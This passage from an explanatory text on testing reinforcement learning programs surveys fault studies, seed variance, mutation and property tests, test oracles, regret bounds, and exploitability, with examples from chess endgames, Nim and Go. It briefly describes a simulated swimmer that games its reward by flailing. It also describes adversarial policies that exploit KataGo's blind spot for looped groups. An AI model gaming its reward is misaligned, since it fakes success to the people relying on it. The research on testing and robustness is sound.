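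Nikanjam and colleagues also built a tool that looks for such faults in the code without running it. It found 75% of the faults in 21 faulty programs and raised no false alarms, but it covers only one learning algorithm, DQN.

Many developers now use an existing library instead of writing the algorithm themselves, so they make different mistakes. Thomas and colleagues studied 2,787 posts with these developers in mind, and only six of the 11 earlier types of mistake reappeared. Their longer list includes shaping bonuses whose potential isn't zero at the end of an episode, end-of-episode flags set at the wrong time, missing normalisation of the agent's observations, and unsuitable settings, such as a poor discount factor. A reviewer could read every line of the code and still miss a poor setting, because whether a discount factor of 0.95 is a mistake depends on the task.

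### Variation between seeds

The random seed affects the network's initial weights, the actions the agent tries and often the environment itself. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents in the robot simulator Gazebo, measured the effect on a hovering task. Five training runs with the same seed produced identical policies, so they provided no more evidence than one run would have. Across five different seeds, the final return had a standard deviation of 7% of its mean.

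Changing only the random seed can greatly change the results of training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues used the algorithm TRPO to train a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times, each with a different seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed so much that a standard significance test gave *p* = 0.0016. A developer who had fixed a bug between the two groups of runs would have concluded that the fix made a large difference.

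Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and found average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. The implementations differed in details that papers often leave out, such as how they fit the estimates of future reward. A tester who compares a new program with an existing one may therefore find a large difference in returns even if neither has a bug in the usual sense.

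At the time, researchers rarely ran enough seeds to notice any of this. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) noted that several well-known codebases included code to search for the best seed. If a program works on only 40% of seeds, someone who tries five and keeps the best will have a working agent 92% of the time. Keeping the best seed is a reasonable way to get a policy for deployment, but it hides how often the program fails.

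Running more seeds takes a lot of compute, so researchers also looked for better ways to use the runs they had. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed *bootstrap sampling* in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. The method draws many random samples, with repeats, from the completed runs and measures how much the result varies between samples. Henderson and colleagues had already used a bootstrap to show how uncertain results from a few runs are. For the algorithm DDPG on HalfCheetah, they found an average return of 5,037, with a 95% confidence interval from 3,664 to 6,574. However, a bootstrap can't reveal a kind of failure that didn't occur in any of the runs.

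The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises running several seeds and saving enough information to rerun each one, and warns that a single lucky seed is not evidence.

### How many runs to require

Suppose a correct program produces a working agent on 80% of seeds and a faulty version does so on 40%. A tester trains *n* agents and passes the program if at least *k* of them work. If *p* is the success rate per seed, the program passes with probability

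$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

| Successes required | Correct program passes | Faulty program passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 run | 80% | 40% |
| 3 in 5 runs | 94% | 32% |
| 13 in 20 runs | 97% | 2% |

The faulty program passes almost a third of the time with five runs, even though the fault halves its success rate. Twenty runs nearly always expose the fault but take four times as much computation.

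A milder fault is much harder to catch. If it lowers the success rate only from 80% to 70%, the program still passes the 20-run test 77% of the time. The tester also has to know that 80% is the right rate to expect, which they can measure on the previous version if the program is established. When both the program and the task are new, nobody knows whether success on 40% of seeds indicates a bug or a hard task.

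### Planting faults to measure a test

Testers can measure how good a test is by deliberately adding faults to a program and counting how many the test detects, a method called *mutation testing*. Each altered program is a *mutant*, a test "kills" a mutant by detecting its fault, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed.

Thomas and colleagues made mutants of a training program by altering its settings, such as using a different discount factor or less training. In reinforcement learning, a difference between a mutant and the original may be only luck, so they trained ten agents with the original program and ten with each mutant, using the same ten seeds. They ran each pair of agents on the starting states from training and compared the numbers of successes and failures. A mutant counted as killed if the difference was statistically significant in at least half the pairs, leaving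 out pairs in which the original did worse. When they repeated the analysis on about 1,700 mutant agents with Agarwal and colleagues' bootstrap method, the two methods agreed 88% of the time.

The choice of task made a large difference. With PPO, the starting states from training exposed an average of 85% of the mutants in Lunar Lander but only 10% in CartPole. The mutants that went undetected in CartPole may be harmless there, like the mistyped discount factor on the first road, but they could do harm in other tasks. CartPole is popular for testing new code because agents learn it quickly, but a program that passes there may have many faults that a harder task would expose.

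### Checking individual steps

A training program is made of small steps, and the right result of each step is often known even when the best policy is not. For example, the textbook algorithm SARSA keeps a table of estimated returns *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

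The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, *r* is the reward, and *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action. If the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the estimate for the next state and action is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, the new estimate should be 7. A program that leaves out γ gets 7.5. It might still train a decent agent, but checking a single update exposes the error.

In a *property test*, the tester writes a rule that should always hold, and a tool generates many inputs to look for a violation. *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, 2025) describes such tests for SARSA and related algorithms. To test the update step, the developer describes the algorithm in a compact notation, and an interpreter computes from it what each update should be, which serves as the test oracle. Other rules concern the task. For instance, a simulated car that is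 moving forward must not end up further back because it braked.

Some rules involve chance. For example, many agents explore by choosing a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, a quarter of the random choices land on the highest-rated action, so the agent should take one of the other three on 7.5% of steps. Ghaffari's test samples many choices and estimates this rate, along with a range that contains it with 95% probability. The program passes if the range is narrow and includes the correct value. This test would have caught the CartPole fault, because that agent never chose anything but the highest-rated action.

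Ghaffari planted faults in the code for eight small tasks. The tests caught at least 90% of the faults in six of the tasks, and 73% and 77% in the other two. They missed some faults because the tool rarely generated extreme values. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the same work, reports that general tests caught almost half of all the faults. Programmers can apply these tests to any task written with the library at no extra effort. Ghaffari also planted 11 faults in SARSA and a variant of it. The compiler rejected some, and the tests caught the rest.

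These high scores come from programs that store their estimates in tables. Ghaffari expects the approach to extend to neural networks, but these would be harder to check because updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Property tests also cannot show whether correct steps will lead to successful learning, because a program with an unsuitable learning rate can pass every test and still train a useless agent.

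### Checking that learning goes in the right direction

A trend test instead checks whether the agent's behaviour increasingly follows the reward over the whole training run, as it should if the program works. *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) automates this test. The method generates ten target policies, each pairing a few reference states with randomly chosen actions. For each target, it builds a reward function that gives a higher reward the closer the agent's state and action are to one of these pairs. "Fuzzy logic" refers to grading this closeness from 0 to 1 rather than as yes or no.

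The program under test then trains an agent on each reward function, and the test measures how well the agent complies with the target behaviour. A training run fails if compliance trends downward overall, or if it levels off and later drops for five periods in a row. The program counts as faulty if fewer than seven of the ten runs pass. Testers don't need to know the best policy for a real task, because the target behaviour is generated as part of the test.

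Zhang and colleagues tried the test on 56 faulty versions of a widely used library, Stable-Baselines3. It caught 19. A team of five people, who watched animations of the agents and studied the reward curves, caught 31. The people did better on Frozen Lake, a simple game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, while the automatic test did slightly better on Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. The test raised no false alarms, but the experiment included only five correct programs. In the doctoral thesis *Design and Evaluation of Test Oracles for Control-CPS and Reinforcement Learning Software*, Zhang (2026) concludes that the method still lags behind human judges on many measures.

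Many faults probably go unnoticed because they slow learning without reversing it. A rising learning curve also doesn't mean the agent has learned the task. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its curve rises as if it were learning to swim, so they recommend watching the trained agent as well.

### Problems with a known good controller

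A stricter approach is to construct a task for which a good solution is known in advance, much as solved games provide a reference for trained policies. Zhang's group did this in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025). They used *linear systems*, in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the present state *x* and the action *u*:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$$

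The matrices *A* and *B* describe how the system behaves. A linear controller chooses *u* = −*Kx*, which makes the next state (*A* − *BK*)*x*. The system is *stable* if the state then returns to zero from any starting point.

Control theory offers a way to prove stability that dates back to the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Choose a matrix *Q*, such as the identity matrix, for which *x*ᵀ*Qx* is positive whenever *x* is not zero. Then look for a matrix *P* with the same property that satisfies

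$$(A-BK)^\top P\,(A-BK) - P + Q = 0$$

If there is such a *P*, the system is stable, and *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px* acts like a stored energy that the controller drains away. Combining the two equations gives

$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) = x_t^\top\big((A-BK)^\top P (A-BK) - P\big)x_t = -x_t^\top Q\, x_t$$

which is negative unless the system is already at zero.

In one dimension, let the next state be 1.2*x* + *u*. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. The controller *u* = −0.7*x* halves it each step. With *Q* = 1, the equation becomes 0.25*P* − *P* + 1 = 0, so *P* = 4/3. Starting from *x* = 3, the energy falls from 12 to 3 in one step.

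Zhang and colleagues generate 20 such systems at random, each with a two-dimensional state and a two-dimensional action. They give the program under test a reward that increases as the energy falls and as the state gets closer to zero:

$$r = e^{-V(x)} + w\,e^{-\lVert x\rVert}$$

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The program doesn't receive the known controller and has to train an agent by trial and error. The known controller only guarantees that a good solution exists.

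The tester then puts each trained agent in 800 random states, lets it take one action in each, and checks whether the energy fell. The *state threshold* is the share of states in which the energy must fall for the agent to count as good. The *agent threshold* is the share of the 20 agents that must be good for the program to pass. With a state threshold of 95% and an agent threshold of 75%, the program passes if at least 15 of the 20 agents each lower the energy in at least 760 of the 800 states.

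The agent doesn't have to match the known controller. In the one-dimensional example, any action that brings the state closer to zero lowers the energy, including one that takes it only from 3 to 2.9. The test therefore doesn't reject a program for finding a different good solution, but it also accepts agents that are far from optimal.

### Results and the comparison with people

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the test on the Stable-Baselines3 versions of three algorithms: A2C, PPO and TD3. They made 56 faulty programs, 53 with invented faults and three with real ones from the library's history. In one of the real faults, the code stored the end-of-episode flag from the wrong step. They compared these with 56 correct programs, but those were only the three originals and copies with harmless changes, such as instructions that do nothing, so the correct half of the benchmark has little variety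 for its size.

They tried 15 combinations of thresholds. Average precision was 94.6%, meaning that the programs the test flagged were usually faulty. Average recall was 55.7%, so the test missed almost half of the faulty programs.

| State and agent thresholds | Faulty programs flagged, of 56 | Correct programs flagged, of 56 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% and 75% | 45 | 15 |
| 97.5% and 75% | 36 | 2 |
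| 95% and 75% | 34 | 0 |
| 90% and 25% | 20 | 0 |
| Human judges | 38 | 38 |

The strictest setting fails an agent if the energy rises in even one of the 800 states. It caught the most faults, but it also flagged all 15 correct versions of TD3. Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds as an open problem. A tester could calibrate them on a trusted version of the same algorithm.

The human judges did no better than chance, flagging exactly as many correct programs as faulty ones. Three people with computer science degrees examined 672 recorded runs from Mountain Car and Pendulum, another simple control task. Each person decided which states counted as faulty, and a run was abnormal if it reached one. A program failed if any of its six runs was abnormal. This rule is harsh, because judges who wrongly rejected 17% of normal runs would flag about 67% of correct programs, close to the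 actual 68%. The judges also spent only about half a minute on each run and saw different tasks from the automatic test. Experts with more time and a more forgiving rule might do considerably better.

### What a pass means

Suppose half of all programs are faulty before testing, as in this benchmark. On average, the test passes 44.3% of faulty programs and 94.8% of correct ones. The chance that a program is faulty after passing is then

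$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.443}{0.5 \times 0.443 + 0.5 \times 0.948} \approx 0.32$$

A pass is useful evidence, but it still leaves a 32% chance of a fault, down from 50%. If only one program in ten were faulty to begin with, a pass would lower the chance to about 5%, and a flag would be right only about 54% of the time. The high precision in the experiment depends partly on the share of programs that were faulty.

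The averages also hide differences between algorithms. With thresholds of 95% and 75%, the test caught 15 of 19 faulty A2C programs but only 8 of 22 faulty PPO programs. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a program is correct for PPO than for A2C.

Even a program that learns every linear system may fail on the task its developers care about. The constructed systems have only two state variables and respond smoothly to the agent's actions. They also give a reward at every step, so they are unlikely to reveal faults that matter when rewards are rare. For example, a program that drops the last reward of each episode would lose very little on such a system, but it would lose the collision penalty in the overtaking task.

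Henderson and colleagues found that the ranking of even correct programs can change from one task to the next. DDPG had the highest average return of four algorithms on HalfCheetah, which has fairly stable dynamics, but the lowest on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that falls over easily. A tester who has checked the program on constructed problems still has to train it on the real task with enough seeds, ideally alongside a trusted implementation.

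## Comparing a policy with a known or bounded optimum

A trained policy's regret is the gap between its expected return and that of an optimal policy. To measure it, a tester must know the optimal return, or at least limits on it. Researchers have computed perfect play for some games and puzzles, so they can count a strong policy's mistakes exactly. For other tasks, a tester can sometimes find upper and lower bounds on the optimal return.

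### Why the optimum is usually out of reach

*Value iteration*, a standard way to solve the Bellman equation, stores an estimated value for every state. It recalculates each estimate from those of the states that can follow, and repeats this until the estimates nearly stop changing. This is practical for millions of states. But if 20 variables describe a robot's state and each can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ states. A computer that updates a billion states per second would need about 3,200 years to update each one once.

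Algorithms can solve a Markov decision process in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis discuss these algorithms in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). This description has to list every state, but developers usually describe a task with a short simulator program. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000), computing the optimal policy in polynomial time is provably impossible for some compact descriptions.

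The problem gets harder if the agent can't observe the whole state, as when the car can't see a motorcycle behind the truck. The best action may then depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With ten possible observations per step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version is PSPACE-complete, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm even less likely than for the better-known NP-complete problems. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for several versions of the problem, fast algorithms that guarantee even a nearly optimal policy are unlikely or impossible.

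These results concern the worst case, and a particular task may have a structure that makes it easy to solve.

### Comparing values instead of actions

A policy can choose different actions from a known optimal policy and still be optimal. A robot crossing a 4×4 grid between opposite corners has 20 equally short routes. If the tester's reference policy takes one of them, a robot that takes any of the other 19 is just as good.

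The tester should therefore compare values. Write *Q\**(*s*, *a*) for the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The cost of choosing *a* is *V\**(*s*) − *Q\**(*s*, *a*), which is zero for every action that ties for best. If *V*<sup>π</sup> is the expected return of the policy under test, these costs add up to its regret:

$$V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

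This holds because, on average, *Q\** equals the reward plus the discounted *V\** of the next state. The later *V\** terms therefore cancel, as the potentials did for shaping bonuses, leaving only *V\**(*s*₀) and the rewards.

In the original overtaking example, following the truck for one step and then acting optimally is worth 1 + 0.9 × 16.92, or about 16.23. This is about 0.69 less than acting optimally from the start. A car that follows forever loses this amount at every step, and the discounted losses add up to 6.92, the regret calculated earlier. A tester can use this breakdown to see which decisions account for most of the regret.

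### Chess endgames

Nobody has solved chess, but *endgame tablebases* list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. Programmers build them by working backwards from checkmate. The files grow quickly with the number of pieces, and *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) reports that the seven-piece tablebases take up more than a hundred terabytes.

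*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Such programs learn by playing against themselves. A policy network suggests moves, a value network estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to examine possible continuations. The researchers tested a strong network and an early one, each with and without a search of 400 simulated continuations.

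They used every position in the non-trivial three- and four-piece endgames where the choice of move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so the program was free to choose among tied moves. Adding up their figures for the six four-piece endgames gives these totals:

| Player | Mistakes in 20.6 million positions | Error rate |
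| --- | --- | --- |
| Early network alone | 2,061,880 | 10% |
| Early network with search | 171,936 | 0.83% |
| Strong network alone | 47,581 | 0.23% |
| Strong network with search | 714 | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames. However, the averages hide weaknesses in rare kinds of position. In endgames with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2% of these, compared with 0.15% of the winning positions. Its error rate also tended to be higher for positions at an uncommon distance from checkmate. A tester who samples positions at random will therefore see few of the cases in which the program is weakest.

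A longer search usually corrected mistakes, but not always quickly. In one position, the program needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. In another, the network ranked the winning move first without any search, but with searches of up to 1,600 simulations, the program switched to a move that only drew.

A later study, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), sampled 1% of the positions in six five-piece endgames. Without search, Leela missed the win in 3.4% of the winning positions with a king, bishop and knight against a king and pawn. Stockfish, a leading program of a different design, missed it in 4.3%. These are still tiny endgames, and no tablebase exists for the openings and middlegames that make up most of a chess game.

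### Nim

In Nim, a tester can compute the best move from any position with a few lines of code. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the winner, write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the columns are:

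| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The 8s and 1s columns are odd, and removing the whole heap of nine makes every column even. The opponent's next move changes only one heap, so it must make at least one column odd. The first player can always make every column even again by reducing a heap that has a one in the highest odd column. The empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps making every column even takes the last counter.

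Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They measured how often the value network correctly said which player was winning, using all 3,840 positions for five heaps and 10,000 random positions for each larger game. The last column below gives the score for answering "the player to move wins" every time, calculated from the rule with every position equally likely:

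| Heaps | Accuracy of the value network | Accuracy of a constant answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis compare the seven-heap result with random guessing. Always giving the same answer is a tougher baseline, and against it even the 90% for five heaps is not evidence that the network learned the rule. The policy network's moves are more informative. They were clearly better than random with five heaps but almost indistinguishable from random with seven.

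The agents still appeared to improve during training. Zhou and Riis also matched each agent against its earlier versions to calculate Elo ratings, which measure how well a player does against others. The seven-heap agent's rating rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. A tester who watched only the rating would have seen steady progress, even though the agent could hardly tell a won position from a lost one.

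Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best result from the standard starting position, from an *expert*, which plays the best move in every legal position. The five-heap agent's policy network gave the winning first move a probability of 97.9%. But if the opponent starts and takes two counters from the heap of seven, the only winning reply is to take seven from the heap of nine. The policy network gave 97.4% to taking eight instead, and the search failed to find the right move in more than 4 million simulations. When the agent moves first, it takes the whole heap of nine, so this position never arises.

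Two further experiments suggest that the difficulty lay in what the network had to learn. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that stored each position separately, the policy's accuracy on five heaps roughly doubled to 80%. When they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, the best strategy became taking one counter at a time, and the networks learned it within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis don't claim that AlphaZero-style learning can never master Nim, and a different network design might do better. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network with directly written weights that scored 100% on Nim, so a network can represent the rule even if self-play doesn't teach it.

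### Bracketing an unknown optimum

If nobody can compute the optimum, a tester can still place it between two limits. The return of any known policy is a lower limit, because the optimum is at least as good, and the best policy found so far gives the tightest one. An upper limit is the best return in a *relaxed* problem, where the agent has all its usual options and some extra advantage, so it can't do worse than in the real problem.

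Suppose the agent scores 80, the best known policy scores 90, and a relaxed problem gives a limit of 100. The agent's regret is then between 10 and 20. The agent passes if the task allows a regret of 25 and fails if it allows only 5. If the task allows 15, the tester needs a better policy or a tighter limit to decide. The scores usually come from simulations, so they have sampling errors. If each could be off by 2 points, the regret could be anywhere from 6 to 24.

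Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, describe a general way to construct the relaxed problem. They let the decision-maker see future random events in advance, then add a penalty for using that knowledge. In the overtaking example, a car with perfect foresight would overtake only when it knew the attempt would succeed, and otherwise wait a step. A successful overtake is worth 0.9 × 20, or 18, so with a success probability *p* the upper limit *U* satisfies

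$$U = 18p + (1-p)(1 + 0.9\,U)$$

At *p* = 0.99, the limit is 17.99, not far above the true optimum of 16.92. At *p* = 0.9, the limit is 17.91, but the true optimum is only 10. Foresight is so valuable at *p* = 0.9 that the limit is a poor guide to how well a car without it can perform. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, identify this as a limitation of assuming perfect information in many problems.

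The penalty corrects for this. One way to set it is to take, after each step, the discounted difference between the value of the state the car reached and the average value of the states it might have reached. For a car that can't see the future, this penalty averages zero because good and bad luck cancel out. A car that can foresee the outcome and overtakes only when it will succeed is penalized every time it overtakes. At *p* = 0.9, success leads to a state worth 20, compared with an average of 8, so the penalty is 0.9 × (20 − 8), or 10.8. Overtaking is then worth only 7.2, so even a car with foresight does better to follow the truck.

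| Success rate | True optimum | Limit with foresight | Limit with foresight and penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 16.92 | 17.99 | 16.92 |
| 90% | 10 | 17.91 | 10 |

The penalty gives the exact optimum here because the values of the next states are known. With estimated values, the bound is looser but still valid, because the penalty averages zero for any policy that doesn't use future information, however inaccurate the estimates are.

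Brown and colleagues obtained tight limits with relatively little extra computation for problems in inventory control and the pricing of financial options. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that repeatedly improves the limit and in principle reaches the true optimum. All these methods need a simulator whose random events the tester can fix in advance, and they must solve a planning problem for each sampled future. For a complicated robot, that problem may itself be too hard to solve. A tester without an upper limit can still show that some regret exists by finding a better policy or by comparing two runs of the same policy.

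### Exploitability

In a game against an opponent, a policy's return depends on how the opponent plays. For two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, researchers therefore compare a policy with a *Nash equilibrium*. This is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. A policy's *exploitability* is how far it falls below that value against the opponent that is worst for it:

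$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here *v* is the value of the game and *u*(π, σ) is the policy's average result against an opponent strategy σ.

In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time, and the value is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each:

| Opponent | Average result per game |
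| --- | --- |
| always rock | 0 |
| always paper | −0.25 |
| always scissors | +0.25 |
| a copy of the player | 0 |

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses half the time and wins a quarter of the time, so its exploitability is 0.25. Testing the player against a copy of itself would not reveal this. Testing it against a varied group of opponents who choose the three options equally often would not reveal it either, because the player's gains against scissors would cancel its losses against paper.

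Finding the strongest opponent against a given policy in a large game is as difficult as finding an optimal policy. But a tester can train an opponent specifically to beat the policy under test, and that opponent's result gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

### Attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. A perfect player that alternated between black and white would win at least 50% of its games against any opponent. KataGo won less than 3%, so its exploitability, measured as how far it fell short of 50%, was at least 47 percentage points.

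The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It wins by steering the game into positions where a group of stones forms a closed loop, and KataGo misjudges which stones will survive. Human experts learned to use this strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator suggests why the program can misjudge groups of stones that form loops. A player can usually judge whether a group is safe by applying a rule of thumb to the points around it, but the rule fails for loops, which hardly ever occur in training games.

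Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made loop positions to its training. The researchers themselves trained a version through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each one:

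| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | larger loop | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | elongated loop | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | loop with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
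| Vision transformer | loop in a crowded position | 78% | 65,536 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

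Tseng and colleagues found the remaining weaknesses in KataGo's defences by training a new attacker after each defence was complete. Testing with only the earlier attacks would have suggested that the defences worked. The version trained on hand-made positions never lost to the original adversary, and the nine-round version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained against. Even if a new attacker fails, it may only have needed more training.

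The transformer's losses rule out the convolutional networks used in earlier Go programs as the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an agent that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. In the interview, Go Magic quotes KataGo's creator as saying that added examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many possible configurations to cover by hand.

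### Superhuman scores

A human score is another lower limit on the optimum. In the example with scores of 80, 90 and 100, suppose the best human scores 70. The agent is superhuman, but its regret is still between 10 and 20.

KataGo is stronger than people in normal play, but it can lose to an adversary that amateurs beat. When the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo played KataGo in July 2026, he received a two-stone handicap and extra time because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that even with these advantages, he lost the first game before winning the next two.

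Self-play games show that chess and Go programs are imperfect. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that Black and White each win some of these games. Chess and Go involve no chance, so perfect play by both sides would always produce the same result. But self-play doesn't reveal how large the errors are or which side made them.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) measured KataGo's errors in Go endgames that a specialised program can solve exactly. On 22 published problems in which White can win by half a point, KataGo's strong network chose a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with a search of 100 positions. Extending the search to as many as 102,400 positions did not reliably help. In easier endgames that KataGo should have won, it beat the exact solver in 90.8% of matches. In one of the published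 problems, KataGo never found the only winning move and estimated its chance of winning at below 40%, although perfect play would have guaranteed a win.

Husna and Müller also cite the board game Awari, which experts had assumed two leading programs played almost perfectly. After researchers solved the game, they found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

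## Finding suboptimal decisions without knowing the optimum

A tester can prove that a policy is suboptimal without knowing the best possible return. The tester only needs a better result, either from a different policy in the same situation or from the same policy in a harder one.

### Bug states

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, define a *bug* as a state from which some other policy would do better than the policy under test. If *V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) is what the policy achieves from state *s* and *V\**(*s*) is the best that any policy could achieve, then *s* is a bug when

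$$|V^{\pi}(s)-V^*(s)|>0$$

Earlier work mostly looked for conditions under which a system fails. This approach makes sense only if a good system could have avoided the failure. If a truck's load falls onto the road two metres in front of the car, the car crashes under every policy. The gap between the tested policy and an optimal one is then zero, so the state is not a bug, even though the crash is a failure.

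*V* can be the return, or the tester can choose a simpler objective, such as avoiding collisions where possible. The choice can change which agent counts as faulty. The car that overtakes with a 99% success rate has no bug when *V* is the return, while the car that follows trucks forever has a gap of 6.92. Under the collision objective, the overtaking car is faulty, because a car that keeps following never collides.

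The definition covers everything that happens after the state, so a state can be a bug even if the action the policy takes there is fine. Steinmetz and colleagues show that checking one action at a time can miss a fault. Suppose a robot only has to reach a goal, however long it takes, and two neighbouring rooms each have a door to it. Moving from either room to the other does no harm, since the robot can still reach the goal from there. But if the policy makes both moves, the robot goes back and forth forever. If rewards for arriving were discounted, each move between the rooms would reduce the reward the robot could still earn, and the check would detect the fault.

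Deciding whether a state is a bug is at least as hard as finding an optimal plan, so Steinmetz and colleagues looked for tests that confirm some bugs but not all. They proved that upper and lower limits on the best achievable result can confirm a bug only if they include a solution better than the policy's own. An upper limit on the return doesn't help confirm a bug, however tight it is.

One study used two methods to look for better plans than those produced by neural network policies for planning puzzles. A program called Aras tried to improve the policy's plan. A *lookahead* tried every sequence of up to two actions and then let the policy continue from there. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, the lookahead found a better plan for 49% of the test states that the policy had solved, and Aras did so for 20%. In Transport, a delivery puzzle, Aras found a better plan for 49%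 and the lookahead for 37%. The true share of suboptimal states could be higher, because each method counts only the states where it found a better plan.

### Making the start easier

In *metamorphic testing*, the tester changes a program's input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and doesn't need to search for a better plan. For example, someone who doesn't know the factorial of 20 can still check that a program's answer for 21 is 21 times its answer for 20. A rule like this is called a *metamorphic relation*. *Gimitest* describes such relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A program that breaks the factorial rule must be wrong, but a wrong program can still satisfy it, for example by returning 0 for every number.

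Testers of driving systems had used relations such as slowing down by 25% in rain, which require knowing how the right action changes. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the difficulty of whole situations. A start *t* *relaxes* a start *s* if, for any policy that succeeds from *s*, some policy succeeds from *t* under the same random events. For example, removing a car from the road relaxes the start, because the agent can drive as it would have with the car there. A policy that does worse from *t* than from *s* must be suboptimal from *t*.

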